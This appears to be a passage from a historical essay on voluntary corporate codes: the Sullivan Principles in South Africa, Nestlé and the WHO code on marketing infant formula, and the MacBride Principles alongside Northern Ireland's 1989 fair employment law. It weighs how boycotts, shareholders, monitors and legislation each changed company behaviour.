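Pressure to reform South African workplaces had been building before Sullivan launched his code in March 1977. In 1973, at least 60,000 workers at nearly 150 factories in Durban went on strike for higher wages, surprising the government, according to Webb's *Diplomacy at Work* (2025). Employers also had reasons to want change. The metal industries' council was already complaining in 1971 about a shortage of skilled artisans, caused partly by reserving skilled jobs for white workers.

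In July 1977 the government appointed a commission under Professor Nic Wiehahn to review its labour laws. The commission published its first findings in May 1979. It recommended allowing black workers to join registered unions, ending the state's reservation of jobs by race, opening apprenticeships more widely and ending the legal requirement for separate facilities. The government adopted these reforms gradually until 1981, including union rights for migrant workers, whom it had at first left out. The commission's recommendations overlapped with much of Sullivan's code, so a company that desegregated its canteen or trained a black artisan after 1979 might have been responding to the code, the new labour law or its own need for skilled staff.

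Sullivan's supporters thought the code deserved credit for the law as well. A committee of signatories that visited South Africa in August 1978 reported that many of the changes the commission was considering had first emerged with the Sullivan Principles, and according to a fact sheet about the code, it had "catalyzed" the commission. The signatories had an interest in believing this. Webb, more cautiously, treats the two reforms as complementary and credits both with speeding up change that black workers had already started.

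Some of the dates are evidence against the stronger claim. Academics at the University of Natal surveyed 454 firms and reported in October 1977 that 181 were prepared to accept black unions and that only 17 were adamantly opposed to both unions and works committees, a weaker form of representation. Sullivan's code was then seven months old and did not yet mention unions. It is unlikely to have persuaded so many employers, most of whom had no reason to sign it.

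Pat Horn, who ran literacy classes for factory workers, remembers that workers at American multinationals and Sullivan signatories generally fared better than those at South African firms. Horn may well be right, but a 1975 study suggests that part of the difference existed before anyone signed. Two years before the code, researchers interviewed 282 firms, 74 of them multinationals, and found that the foreign-owned firms showed above-average support for trade unions. The study covered foreign firms in general, so it can't show how the future signatories compared with other American companies.

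During the recession of the early 1980s, signatories were shrinking and had few vacancies, so even a company that trained its black employees well might have had nowhere to promote them. Some of the disappointing figures may therefore understate what companies were willing to do. But a promise to promote black employees helps them less if the company keeps it only when it is hiring.

### How workers used the code against the companies

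Evidence from the workplace seems to support the code more than the statistics do. Before 1979 black unions had no legal standing, so some concentrated on foreign-owned plants. Alec Erwin, a union leader, explains that unions in Europe or the United States could then press the parent company to recognise the South African union. The South African unions could also quote Sullivan's code to managers whose head office had signed it.

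Colgate-Palmolive is the clearest case. In 1980 the Chemical Workers' Industrial Union asked to negotiate for the company's workers. Colgate refused to meet the union's representatives, saying that it paid well and did more for its workers than any union could. It also insisted that the union go through the industrial council, an official bargaining body that the union said had been set up to serve other workers. In December Bonner wrote to Sullivan, arguing that Sullivan's statements in South Africa meant signatories should recognise any union, registered or not, and that Colgate was obstructing this.

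Rather than rely on Sullivan's answer, the union called a national boycott of Colgate's soap, detergent and toothpaste in May 1981 and distributed more than 15,000 posters and stickers. Colgate responded with pamphlets and free samples in the black townships. It had already offered workers a free burial scheme, but they replied that they wanted their demands met now, "not when we're dead". After two thirds of the members voted to strike, the company gave in and signed a recognition agreement on 21 August 1981.

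Bonner recalls that the code was useful because its demands were concrete. Workers also used it inside the plant. When a foreman tried to stop a black worker from washing in the white changing room, the shop steward Dusty Ngwane told him that the Sullivan Principles gave people the right to wash there, but they still had to leave. Because of the code, Ngwane knew exactly which promise the company was breaking, but he had no one to enforce it.

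It is hard to say whether Colgate would have recognised the union without the code. The threat to its sales and production came from the boycott and the strike vote, which could have happened anyway. Bonner was also remembering events from forty years earlier, and admitted to "surmising a bit". Most likely, the code made Colgate's refusal harder to defend, especially to Americans, and so made the boycott a little easier to organise.

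At Ford the union's own power seems to have mattered even more. In late October 1979 the African workforce at a Port Elizabeth plant walked out, led by Thozamile Botha, a Ford worker and community organiser. The company fired more than 700 workers after further stoppages, and another 1,400 at two other plants boycotted their canteens in sympathy. *Diplomacy at Work* describes how the United Automobile Workers, the American car workers' union, pressed Ford in Detroit, and how the American consul-general in Cape Town argued for rehiring. Ford reopened its employment offices on 2 January 1980 and eventually agreed to reinstate everyone, but Botha fled to Lesotho after the government put him under house arrest.

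Sullivan's part in this was small. An American diplomat reported that Sullivan and his associates had met the dispute with "a deafening silence". Sullivan wrote privately to Henry Ford II that the workers' rights must be fully protected, but his letter is dated 4 January, when the rehiring was already under way. Several workers later said that both the code and the union were important in the negotiations. Xolile Mini, who had worked at Ford and General Motors, remembers telling Sullivan in person that the union had forced the company to apply his principles and deserved more of the credit.

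Webb also discusses BorgWarner, an American maker of car parts, which agreed in 1980 to negotiate with a union at its plant. The union then won increases that more than doubled the monthly minimum wage. Webb doesn't describe the union citing the Sullivan code, so the case is better evidence of what a recognised union could achieve than of what workers could do with the code. In October 1980, Arthur D. Little gave BorgWarner a failing grade. Colgate held the top grade while refusing to meet its workers' union, so an investor who trusted the grades would have kept Colgate's shares and sold BorgWarner's.

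### The charge of camouflage

Schmidt's 1980 book *Decoding Corporate Camouflage* argued that such codes either were ineffective or prolonged apartheid, because vague promises of black advancement gave companies a reformist cover for staying. Black South African unionists also used the phrase "corporate camouflage", according to Multinational Monitor, which reported that for many companies signing defused public outrage and prevented the economic retaliation that non-signatories often suffered. By 1985, of the fifty largest American industrial companies, all those doing business in South Africa had signed except Boeing and U.S. Steel. Emma Mashinini, who led a union of shop and catering workers, called the code "just good cosmetics for the outside world".

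Part of the charge is easy to support. The code let Harvard and other universities invest selectively when students demanded that they sell their shares. Trustees who might have had to choose between selling all those shares and openly defending companies that invested in South Africa under apartheid could instead point to a company's grade under the code.

The South African government evidently did not see integrated canteens and washrooms as much of a threat to white rule. Prime Minister P. W. Botha and his foreign minister, Pik Botha, both accepted the Sullivan Principles, and Pik Botha campaigned for parliament in 1979 on abolishing "petty apartheid", meaning segregation in such places. Meanwhile the government went on removing black people by force to the homelands. It could also still demand what it needed from American companies. In 1983 Standard Oil of California told Sullivan's organisation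 that it was under an order to sell to the police and the military.

Defenders of the code reply that it drew companies into commitments that Sullivan later strengthened. Companies that had refused in 1977 to challenge apartheid law promised in 1984 to lobby against it. Seidman accepts that the commitments grew but credits the code's opponents. In her view, companies accepted each new demand because activists kept rejecting the code and calling for complete withdrawal, which made a tougher code look like the better option.

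I find no way to date the delay, if there was one.

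## Nestlé, the churches and the code on marketing infant formula

Leon Sullivan wrote his code with the companies that were to sign it. In the infant formula dispute of the same years, churches began by opposing the companies. They used their shares to put pressure on the manufacturers and joined a boycott of the largest one, Nestlé, while the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, drew up a code. Several churches later stopped boycotting Nestlé, and some became its investors. We can therefore compare what Nestlé conceded while churches were campaigning against it with what it did afterwards.

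### The complaint against formula

Formula is a manufactured substitute for breast milk. Using it safely takes clean water, decent sanitation, a parent who can read the instructions and enough money to keep buying the powder. Most of the manufacturers' biggest markets lacked many or all of these, according to *The Boycott Book*, a campaign history from the World Alliance for Breastfeeding Action (WABA). Babies whose parents could not afford enough powder became malnourished, and unsafe bottles caused diarrhoea and other infections. A mother's milk also dries up if she stops breastfeeding, so a free tin of formula in the first weeks can leave a family dependent on a product it can't afford.

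The companies replied that formula gave mothers a choice. Patricia Young, a boycott campaigner, answered in 1980 that a choice is not free if the mother has heard only from advertisers, cannot go back to breastfeeding, or must give up another necessity to pay for formula. Campaigners therefore mostly attacked the marketing, including advertisements, free samples and "milk nurses" (company employees who advised new mothers).

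In 1974 the British charity War on Want published a report called *The Baby Killer*, and a Swiss group translated it under the title "Nestlé Kills Babies". Nestlé sued the group for libel and won, but the fine was nominal and, according to the World Alliance for Breastfeeding Action, the judge strongly criticized the company's marketing.

### Nuns, shareholders and boycotters

American churches started with companies whose shares they could buy. The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility began studying bottle feeding in 1973. It bought shares in Abbott, whose Ross division made formula, and in 1976 the company agreed to change its marketing policies.

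Bristol-Myers was harder to persuade. The Sisters of the Precious Blood, a congregation of 550 Catholic nuns based in Dayton, Ohio, held some of its shares and proposed a resolution asking it to change how it marketed formula. The company said it sold formula only in countries where enough customers could afford it, and promoted it only through medical professionals. The sisters pointed out that the formula was on sale in Indonesia and Sri Lanka, where annual wealth per person was under $200, and that many of the "medical personnel" were company employees. The resolution failed. In April 1976 the sisters sued in a federal court in New York, arguing that the company had misled its shareholders about its marketing. They lost and appealed, and Bristol-Myers then settled by agreeing to send out a report by the nuns and the Interfaith Center. By February 1978 its vice chairman, Frank Sprole, was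 saying that the company had forbidden consumer advertising and had stopped giving free samples and using milk nurses.

If Sprole's statement was accurate, Bristol-Myers was constrained even though it signed no code, since it gave up selling methods that presumably brought in customers. The nuns could embarrass the company in front of its other shareholders, and they could sue because companies have a legal duty not to mislead shareholders, so the constraint came partly from the law.

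Because Nestlé was Swiss, American churches had no comparable way to put pressure on it as shareholders. WABA traces the idea of a boycott to a screening of the film *Bottle Babies*, after which the audience asked the organisers what they were going to do about it. In July 1977 a group at the University of Minnesota's Newman Center, a Catholic student centre, launched the boycott, and the Infant Formula Action Coalition (INFACT) formed to run it. According to *Action for Corporate Accountability*, the Minnesota Historical Society's inventory of the campaigners' papers, they chose Nestlé because it was the largest producer, with 60% of the formula market in poor countries.

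In 1978 the National Council of Churches, the main federation of Protestant and Orthodox churches in the United States, endorsed the Nestlé boycott. The following year it joined INFACT in sponsoring the meeting that created the International Nestlé Boycott Committee, which negotiated on behalf of 49 organisations. Oswaldo Ballarin, the head of Nestlé's Brazilian company, told a Senate subcommittee in 1978 that the campaign was part of a worldwide conspiracy by the World Council of Churches against free enterprise. Senator Edward Kennedy responded with disbelief.

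### The 1981 code

In October 1979, WHO and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, held a meeting in Geneva that called for an end to the promotion of artificial feeding and for international marketing rules. The industry agreed to follow the recommendations. About four months later, in early 1980, Nestlé and three American manufacturers withdrew that promise at hearings in the US House of Representatives. According to the World Alliance for Breastfeeding Action (WABA), Nestlé attended only under threat of a subpoena.

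On 21 May 1981 the World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, adopted the International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes. Only the United States voted against it. The code allows companies to sell formula but restricts how they do so. Under its main rules they may not:

- advertise or promote formula to the public, or give mothers free samples;
- promote formula through hospitals and clinics, or send company staff to advise mothers there;
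- offer health workers gifts to win their support;
- pay sales staff bonuses based on how much formula they sell;
- use labels that idealise bottle feeding or leave out warnings and advice on breastfeeding.

The code is legally a recommendation. WHO's *Maternal, infant and young child nutrition* (2023) refers to the national measures that give effect to it, and a company that breaks the code breaks the law only where a government has passed one. Under the code, however, manufacturers should follow it whether or not a government has acted. In a country without a law, a company's promise to do so is a voluntary pledge, and it is much more exact than Sullivan's principles because anyone can check, for example, whether a mother left hospital with a free tin of formula.

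### The Muskie commission

In March 1982, Nestlé issued instructions to its staff on following the code and set up the Nestlé Infant Formula Audit Commission to check compliance. The company paid for the commission. Its chairman was Edmund Muskie, a former senator and secretary of state, and its members included clergy, which gave Nestlé something to show the churches behind the boycott. According to Muskie and Greenwald's *The Nestle Infant Formula Audit Commission as a Model* (1986), Nestlé created the commission through its Coordination Center for Nutrition. According to the Minnesota inventory, that office was devoted to defusing the formula issue and improving Nestlé's image in the United States.

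The commission investigated accusations from INFACT and the boycott committee, decided whether they were valid and recommended what Nestlé should do. At a Nestlé press conference on 14 October 1982, Muskie praised the company's willingness to change. Under questioning, he added that the commission could not give Nestlé a clean bill of health because "we do not monitor the field", Millar reported in *Nestle Claiming New Reforms*.

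Arthur D. Little had graded Sullivan's signatories mostly on the companies' own answers. Muskie's commission got its accusations from Nestlé's opponents, which was probably an improvement, because they had a reason to look for breaches. But they were a small volunteer movement and could not watch every country where Nestlé sold formula. On the day of the press conference, INFACT announced 30 breaches in eight countries, including free samples, promotion to mothers in hospitals and lobbying against legislation.

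Nestlé did tighten its rules. The revised instructions it announced that day told staff not to employ "mothercraft nurses", not to advertise formula to mothers or the public, and to discourage shops from promoting it. They also applied the code to formula for children of any age. Douglas Johnson, INFACT's chairman, was pleased with some of the changes but said the instructions still fell short of the code. Nestlé was facing the boycott, the new code and the commission at the same time, so it is hard to say which of them led to the revision.

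### How the boycott ended and began again

On 24 January 1984 Nestlé agreed to follow the code everywhere except Western Europe, and on 4 October the boycott committee ended the boycott. Muskie and Greenwald say the commission was instrumental in settling the controversy. It may well have helped by ruling on particular complaints. But Nestlé made the agreement with the boycott committee in return for an end to the boycott, so the boycott is the likelier reason it settled.

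INFACT doubted that Nestlé would keep its word without pressure, and paid for a programme to monitor the company abroad. In 1985 INFACT's governing body turned to a new campaign against General Electric's part in making nuclear weapons. The staff who wanted to keep campaigning on infant formula left in January 1986 and formed what became Action for Corporate Accountability. From late 1984 to 1988, Nestlé had a pledge to keep and was subject to some monitoring, but faced no boycott.

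The next dispute was over free formula for hospitals. Free supplies make it easy for maternity wards to bottle-feed, and a mother may go home with less milk of her own and a particular brand of formula. Nestlé's 1982 instructions had allowed free or cheap supplies for children who could not breastfeed. In December 1985 experts convened by WHO and UNICEF called for an end to free supplies in hospitals and maternity wards, and the World Health Assembly passed a resolution against them in May 1986. After monitors found Nestlé breaking the code in 1987 and 1988, Action for Corporate Accountability told Nestlé and another manufacturer, American Home Products, to stop supplying hospitals in this way or face a new boycott. WABA dates the boycott's relaunch to 4 October 1988, exactly four years after the first one ended, while the Minnesota inventory puts it in 1989.

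### The Church of England's own research

The Church of England's governing body, the General Synod, first supported the boycott in 1991. In 1994 there was also a move to sell the church's Nestlé shares. Baby Milk Action, the group that campaigns for the boycott in Britain, says that Nestlé lobbied extremely hard against the sale, and that the synod instead suspended its support for the boycott and arranged its own research. Baby Milk Action is a party to the dispute, though it quotes many of the churches' own documents.

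The church joined other church groups, development organisations and academics to form the Interagency Group on Breastfeeding Monitoring, which had 27 members according to Down To Earth's *Wrong tactics* (1997). The group deliberately left out Baby Milk Action and its international network, which made it harder for Nestlé to dismiss the results as its opponents' work. It also invited Nestlé to comment on the research plan beforehand, but Nestlé declined.

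The researchers asked more than 3,000 women in Bangladesh, Poland, South Africa and Thailand whether companies had given them free samples. They also asked what companies had given to clinics and their staff, and compared the companies' information materials with the code. The group published its report, *Cracking the Code*, in 1997, and a peer-reviewed paper followed in the *British Medical Journal* in 1998. The Independent's *Baby milk rules `being flouted'* gives the main results. In Bangkok 97 of 370 mothers (26%) had received free samples, compared with 1 of 385 in Bangladesh. In some places companies had given up to half of health facilities samples that staff were not using for research or evaluation, and had given presents to up to a fifth of health workers. In Warsaw 56% of facilities had information from companies that broke the code.

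These rates cover all manufacturers together, so they don't show whether Nestlé behaved better or worse than its rivals after about 15 years of special attention. The report did find "systematic violations" by Nestlé and other companies. Nestlé attacked the research, and UNICEF wrote to the company's chief executive, Peter Brabeck-Letmathé, that the research supported UNICEF's findings.

The synod accepted the report, and the church's press release said that the major manufacturers were "jeopardising the lives of infants". But the synod did not return to the boycott, partly because Nestlé was not the only offender and partly because the Church Commissioners, who manage much of the church's wealth, proposed to press the company as shareholders. The first reason is fair, but campaigners had chosen one target because it's easier to organise shoppers against one company than against twenty. It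 is unknown whether the shareholder approach worked. Baby Milk Action says it has asked the Commissioners over the years what they achieved and has never heard of any result.

### Why other churches stopped boycotting

The Methodist Church's investment board also argued that it could do more as a shareholder. In 2006 the Methodist Conference adopted texts that accepted this argument but recognised that some members might, in conscience, continue the boycott. By 2015 the board held 25,000 Nestlé shares worth £1.125 million, which Baby Milk Action (2015) estimated had earned the church about £250,000 since 2007. For years the church's committee on ethical investment had encouraged Nestlé to engage with FTSE4Good, a stock-market index of companies that meet certain ethical criteria.

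In July 2010 the United Reformed Church's assembly renewed its boycott of Nestlé but expected to end it if the FTSE4Good index admitted the company. That month Nestlé changed its instructions to let staff advertise milk for children over one year old even when it had the same brand name as an infant formula. In September FTSE relaxed its criteria on formula. Its chief executive said the old criteria had excluded every company in the sector, so FTSE could not engage with any of them. Nestlé joined the index in March 2011, and the church's mission committee gave instructions to end the boycott.

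FTSE's argument was reasonable, because an index that no company can join gives companies no reason to improve. But the church had let FTSE's standard decide the matter, and FTSE lowered that standard just before Nestlé met it. The Methodists acknowledged in a 2015 report that Nestlé's revised instructions made it possible to promote infant formula brands.

Baby Milk Action replies to the churches that none of them ever declared the problem solved, and that no one needs shares in Nestlé to talk to its executives, since campaigners had done so for decades. It also says public pressure has been more successful. For example, Nestlé agreed to stop describing formula as the "natural start" for babies after a campaign during a company forum in October 2014.

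The churches' decisions were useful to Nestlé. In December 2009 a Nestlé vice-president, Niels Christiansen, assured a meeting of church investors that the company would not use their decisions for public relations. Nestlé's website later cited the Church of England, the Methodists and the United Reformed Church among those that no longer backed the boycott. Nestlé also overstated its endorsement from the FTSE4Good index. In January 2014 Brabeck-Letmathé told the *Guardian* that FTSE4Good's checks proved that Nestlé complied with the WHO code, although FTSE had reminded the company in 2011 that it assessed firms against its own criteria.

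### The marketing index

The Access to Nutrition Initiative (ATNI), a non-profit organisation that ranks food companies, has compared formula makers' marketing with the code for over a decade. ATNI's *BMS Index 2024* (2024), supported by the Gates Foundation, covers 18 companies with about 76% of world sales of breast-milk substitutes (BMS). Researchers looked at labels, websites, social media, online shops, television and print in five countries and found 1,614 breaches. FrieslandCampina scored highest, at 37%, and eight companies scored zero.

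Nestlé scored 21.2%, according to ATNI's *Nestlé Scorecard BMS Index 2024* (2024), which lists 219 breaches:

| Country | Labels | Online | Television and print | Total | Country score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 30 | 14 | 0 | 44 | 0% |
| Germany | 28 | 2 | 2 | 32 | 0% |
| Indonesia | 9 | 54 | 21 | 84 | 0% |
| United States | 5 | 10 | 2 | 17 | 33% |
| Vietnam | 13 | 29 | 0 | 42 | 0% |

ATNI gives a company 0% for any country with more than 20 breaches and 33% for one with 11 to 20. Nestlé scored 33% in the United States, where it had sold its Good Start formula brand in late 2022, and 0% in the other four countries, so its average for conduct was 6.6%. It scored 35.7% for its policies and management, and its overall score of 21.2% is the mean of the two. The bands are crude because a company with 21 breaches gets the same zero as one with 84. A company that sells many products also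 has more labels to get wrong.

Nestlé can have a serious compliance system and still commit so many breaches because its own policy is narrower than the code. It scored 91.7% on the scorecard for implementation and monitoring, which covers things like staff training and handling breaches of that policy. The policy covers ordinary infant formula worldwide, an improvement on 2021, when it did so only in countries that Nestlé considers higher-risk. It covers formula for babies of six to twelve months only in those countries, and it leaves out growing-up milks, which are for children aged one to three. WHO guidance of 2016 brought growing-up milks under the code, and most of Nestlé's breaches concerned them. Much of the conduct that ATNI objects to follows company policy, so this isn't quite decoupling. According to Baby Milk Action, Nestlé itself has said that its policies permit 90% of the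 breaches that campaigners document.

When the Changing Markets Foundation, a campaign group, criticised Nestlé's baby milk in 2018, the company said that it followed the WHO code and applied its own policy where that was stricter than national law, as BusinessLIVE's *Nestlé forced to defend its baby milk after Changing Markets Foundation report* (2018) reported. ATNI's findings for ordinary infant formula fit the claim about Nestlé's own policy, but whether the company follows the code depends on its reading of which products the code covers.

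Nestlé had one of the five highest ATNI scores in 2024, well ahead of Abbott and Reckitt, which both scored below 10%. FrieslandCampina, which was never the boycott's target, scored higher than Nestlé. The scores can't show whether Nestlé has improved over the long run, because ATNI has changed its method since 2021, as a spokesperson told NutraIngredients (*Danone, Nestlé, Kraft Heinz baby food ‘unfit for promotion’*, 2024).

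### Boycott, commission or law

The first boycott is the most likely cause of Nestlé's change in policy. The company withdrew its 1979 promise within months, but after seven years of boycott it accepted the code for most of the world. The commission's own effect is the hardest to identify. It handled complaints that boycotters brought, and its chairman admitted that it did not know what was happening where Nestlé sold formula.

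The strongest evidence on what mothers received favours national law. Of the four countries in the BMJ study, only Bangladesh had a law on formula marketing, and mothers there reported almost no free samples. But the countries differed in other ways too. Companies may have had less to gain from giving away tins in a country as poor as Bangladesh, and there are no figures from before its law. ATNI found a similar pattern between products. More than half of the 1,614 breaches (893) concerned growing-up milks, and ATNI suggests this is because formula for younger babies is more strictly regulated.

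WHO's latest status report, *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2026), covers laws in 194 countries and links stronger laws to higher breastfeeding rates. *World Breastfeeding Week* (2026), from PMNCH, a health partnership that WHO hosts, reports that exclusive breastfeeding averages 54% in countries whose laws substantially match the code and 24% in countries with no legal measures. Part of this gap probably exists because strict laws may be easier to pass in countries where most mothers already breastfeed.

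Laws have spread slowly. Down To Earth reported that the number of countries with some legal measure rose from 103 in 2011 to 135 in WHO's next analysis, and Dairy Business MEA's *WHO report highlights gaps in implementation of Breast-Milk Substitute marketing regulations* (2024) put it at 146 in March 2024. Only 33 of the 146 had laws that substantially matched the code. According to the Global Breastfeeding Collective, these counts list countries that rely on voluntary agreements with companies under "no legal measures", together with countries that have done nothing.

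Passing a law is not enough either. *Breastfeeding inequities in South Africa*, a review of research, concludes that the country's 2012 regulation had limited effect and that breaches were still common. *Violations of International Code of Breast‐milk Substitutes (BMS) in commercial settings* (Sheikh, Akter and colleagues, 2022) notes evidence of continuing breaches in Bangladesh despite the country's adoption of the code. But a law lets an official act without waiting for shoppers or shareholders, or for a church or campaigner to persuade a company to accept the official's authority. In October 2026, India's food regulator sent notices to Nestlé and Abbott over their claims and promotions for infant formula (Mishra, 2026, *India regulator pulls up Nestlé, Abbott over infant-formula violations*).

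## The MacBride Principles and fair employment law in Northern Ireland

Countries with a law on formula marketing differ from those without one in many other ways, so it is hard to isolate the law's effect. Northern Ireland allows a closer comparison. Employers there first signed a voluntary declaration against discrimination. American campaigners then promoted a stricter code modelled on Sullivan's, and from 1990 the law required employers to count their staff by religion and report the figures to a regulator.

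### Job discrimination and an unchecked declaration

Protestant politicians governed Northern Ireland from its creation in 1921 until 1972, and Catholics did much worse in its labour market. In 1971 male unemployment was 17.3% among Catholics and 6.6% among Protestants (Rowland, McVicar and Shuttleworth, 2018, *The Evolution of Catholic-Protestant Labour Market Inequality in Northern Ireland, 1983-2014*). Protestants held more white-collar jobs and dominated shipbuilding and engineering. Many employers recruited by word of mouth, which favoured the friends and relatives of their staff. Researchers still disagree about how much of the gap came from discrimination, because Catholics also tended to live further from the main centres of employment and fewer of them had qualifications.

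In 1976 Parliament banned religious discrimination at work and set up a Fair Employment Agency. The agency asked employers to sign a Declaration of Principle and Intent, and those who did could call themselves equal opportunity employers. *Fair Employment in Northern Ireland* (Russell, 2012) reports that about 8,000 had signed by 1987. Researchers then asked personnel managers about their companies' practices. More than three quarters of signatories had failed to adopt each of the fair practices in question, and only a quarter had reviewed how they recruited. The agency made no systematic checks, and in 1980–81 it had just 12 staff besides its chief executive. The declaration is a clear case of decoupling, in which companies make a formal commitment but do not put it into practice.

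### The nine principles

The MacBride Principles came from the Irish National Caucus, a Washington lobby group led by Sean McManus, a Catholic priest. The group had asked most American companies in Northern Ireland for a religious breakdown of their workforces years before any law required one, according to Covert History's *The Mac Bride Principles* (2025). The group launched the code in November 1984. A confidential British briefing, PRONI (1988), adds that the New York City comptroller's office later helped with the drafting.

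The code was named after its sponsor, Seán MacBride, a founder of Amnesty International who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1974. He had also been Ireland's foreign minister and, in the 1930s, chief of staff of the Irish Republican Army (IRA). The prize impressed American legislators, but he was controversial in Northern Ireland.

The principles asked American companies there:

1. to raise the share of under-represented religious groups at every level of the workforce;
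2. to protect minority employees at work and on the journey to and from it;
3. to ban provocative religious or political emblems from the workplace;
4. to advertise every job publicly and make a special effort to attract under-represented groups;
5. to make sure that layoffs and recalls did not favour one religious group;
6. to end job reservations, apprenticeship rules and other criteria that discriminated by religion;
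7. to train substantial numbers of minority employees for skilled jobs;
8. to identify and recruit minority employees who could be promoted;
9. to put a senior manager in charge and set timetables.

In 1986 MacBride issued longer explanations of the principles, called "amplifications", which also required signatories to report every year to an independent monitor. An American research organisation for investors took on the monitoring, according to McCrudden, Muttarak and colleagues in *Affirmative Action without Quotas in Northern Ireland*.

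### Churches, pension funds and state laws

McManus wanted a campaign that relied on American investors and buyers rather than on the good faith of the British government. *The Macbride Principles* (McManus, 1997) lists supporters including the National Council of Churches, the Episcopal Church, Cardinal O'Connor of New York and the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, which had organised church shareholders against the formula makers. In September 1987, the investment committee of the Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) received a report on the code that described job discrimination as both a cause and an effect of Northern Ireland's divisions.

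Shareholder votes achieved little by themselves. Most American companies in Northern Ireland faced resolutions on the code, but by 1989 the average resolution won less than 10% of the vote, according to *Policy Review of Government's Response to the MacBride Campaign* (1989), an internal British paper that the Public Record Office of Northern Ireland (PRONI) has released.

State and city laws could cost companies more. Some directed public pension funds to use their shares in support of the principles. Under the laws of New York City and several other cities, a company could lose a city contract if its Northern Irish subsidiary did not comply. By 1997, McManus counted 16 states with MacBride laws and more than 40 cities that had passed or endorsed the code. But McCrudden and colleagues note that, unlike in the case of South Africa, there was no substantial move to force investors to sell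 shares in companies that refused to sign.

The British government lobbied against these laws, and from December 1987 it paid professional lobbyists to help. In Utah, the threat of a visit from a British vice consul persuaded a sponsor to withdraw a bill. In California, the government had to fight a bill until the governor vetoed it. The PRONI review counted eight states where the government had blocked legislation in 1989. It estimated that the whole effort cost about £400,000 over four years, while campaigners alleged up to $120 million. Sean Neeson, a politician from the centrist Alliance Party, visited the United States more than twenty times as a witness against the code, and Northern Ireland's investment agency paid his salary, according to Northern Visions.

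### The objections and the replies

Opponents mainly argued that the code would reduce employment in Northern Ireland, because questionnaires, resolutions and boycotts might drive some companies out and keep others from coming. The Social Democratic and Labour Party, which drew its votes mainly from Catholics, also opposed the campaign, so the objection was harder to dismiss as a defence of Protestant privilege.

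The evidence that the campaign deterred investment was thin. David Fell, who headed the region's economic development department, wrote in 1987 that no new American investment had arrived since 1984, "for whatever reasons", and the armed conflict alone could have explained this. The 1989 review reported suggestions that General Motors had sold its Belfast plant partly because of the campaign. But it also said that the effect on potential investors was almost impossible to assess, and that the companies already there seemed to be coping.

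McManus replied that the code did not call for companies to withdraw or for investors to sell their shares. That was true of the nine principles, but some of the laws based on them, such as Connecticut's, provided for selling shares. In a later joint call, Catholic and Protestant churches in Ireland and the United States acknowledged that many Americans supported the amplified principles as a non-violent way to promote fair employment. They urged those supporters to back investment and job creation too, and not to use the principles to discourage investment.

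The other objection was legal. Northern Irish law protected Protestants and Catholics alike, so a company that trained or promoted people because they were Catholic would break it. British officials thought the seventh and eighth principles required this, and said the second principle made employers responsible for safety on streets they did not control. MacBride's amplifications answered most of these objections by asking for "reasonable good faith efforts" and stating that training should be open to everyone. But by 1989 only two American laws had used the amplified text, so the amplifications did not answer the objections to most of the laws that had passed.

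British officials also believed that most campaigners' real aim was to discredit British rule. That was probably true of some, but campaigners' motives do not determine whether a code is fair or useful.

### When the companies signed

In 1989 the British review stated that no company had adopted the principles, and that companies had largely followed the government's lead in refusing. By 1997, McManus listed 44 companies, including Ford, IBM and General Motors, that had agreed to "make all lawful efforts" to implement them.

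The word "lawful" removed the legal objection, and the timing suggests that the promise by then required little extra of companies. From January 1990, a British law required many of the same practices from every sizeable employer in Northern Ireland. A company that agreed to the principles after that date was mostly promising to do what it already had to do, so the promise did little to constrain it, though it did protect the company's American contracts.

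### How the 1989 Act works

The Fair Employment (Northern Ireland) Act 1989 replaced the old agency with a stronger Fair Employment Commission, which later became part of the Equality Commission. Under the Act:

- Private employers with more than 25 full-time staff had to register with the commission, and the threshold fell to more than ten in 1992. Public bodies counted as registered automatically.
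- Each year employers send the commission a return showing how many of their staff are Protestant and how many Catholic. Public bodies and the largest private employers also had to report on job applicants, a duty that now covers smaller firms too. The commission publishes figures for named employers.
- At least once every three years, employers review their recruitment, training and promotion to judge whether both communities enjoy "fair participation". In practice this means comparing the workforce with the people available for work in the area.
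- If one community is under-represented, the employer considers affirmative action, such as advertisements that welcome its applicants or visits to its schools. Where practicable, the employer also sets out how much progress to expect and by when. Quotas remain unlawful.
- The commission can negotiate an agreement with the employer or, if persuasion fails, impose a binding one.

Individuals don't have to fill in the questionnaire about their religion, but Equinet (2014), a network of European equality bodies, reports very high compliance. An employer that persistently fails in its duties can lose access to government grants and public contracts, according to CAIN, Ulster University's archive on the conflict. Mondaq's *Fair Employment Monitoring* describes a recent fine of £2,000 for a lesser breach. Workers can also take discrimination claims to a tribunal, which can award unlimited compensation.

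The main difference from the Sullivan scheme is who controls the reporting. Sullivan's signatories mostly described their own conduct and paid the firm that graded them. Northern Irish employers also supply their own figures, but the law requires them to do so in a form the state prescribes, and to a regulator they do not pay.

### Did the American campaign hasten the Act?

Some of the pressure for a new law came from inside Northern Ireland. An official human rights commission began reviewing the 1976 Act in January 1985, two months after the launch of the MacBride Principles. In its survey, 85% of personnel managers said the Act had no effect on their policies. A 1985 government study also found Catholics still at a serious disadvantage after almost ten years of anti-discrimination law. The commission recommended compulsory monitoring in October 1987, and the government accepted the recommendation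 in May 1988.

The government's own papers nevertheless suggest that the campaign deserves some of the credit. Fell wrote in 1987 that the campaign had made the credibility of the government's commitment to fair employment "a major objective", and that real progress on the ground was therefore needed. In November Tom King, the minister responsible for Northern Ireland, told the British ambassador in Washington that he would rather spend resources on fair employment at home than on fighting the campaign in America. The Irish News' *State papers* (2016), which reports these exchanges, presents the 1989 Act as the result.

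Most likely the domestic review supplied the content of the law, and the campaign made it politically harder for the government to pass a weak law or none. British lobbyists told American legislators that the code was unnecessary because Britain's own law was tougher, which was credible only if the law really was tougher.

In the packaging experiments by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, voluntary action by companies reduced support for regulation. The MacBride campaign seems to have had the opposite effect, perhaps because the companies refused to sign. Ministers could not point to a successful private code, and the official survey had just discredited the voluntary declaration.

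### The Catholic share of jobs

In 1990 Catholics made up 34.9% of full-time staff at monitored employers. By 2010 the figure was 45.4%, according to Russell. In 2023 Catholics were 50.5% of all monitored staff, according to the Equality Commission for Northern Ireland's *Fair Employment Monitoring Report No.34*. These percentages leave out people whose background employers could not determine, who were 5.6% of the total in 1990 and 16.2% in 2023.

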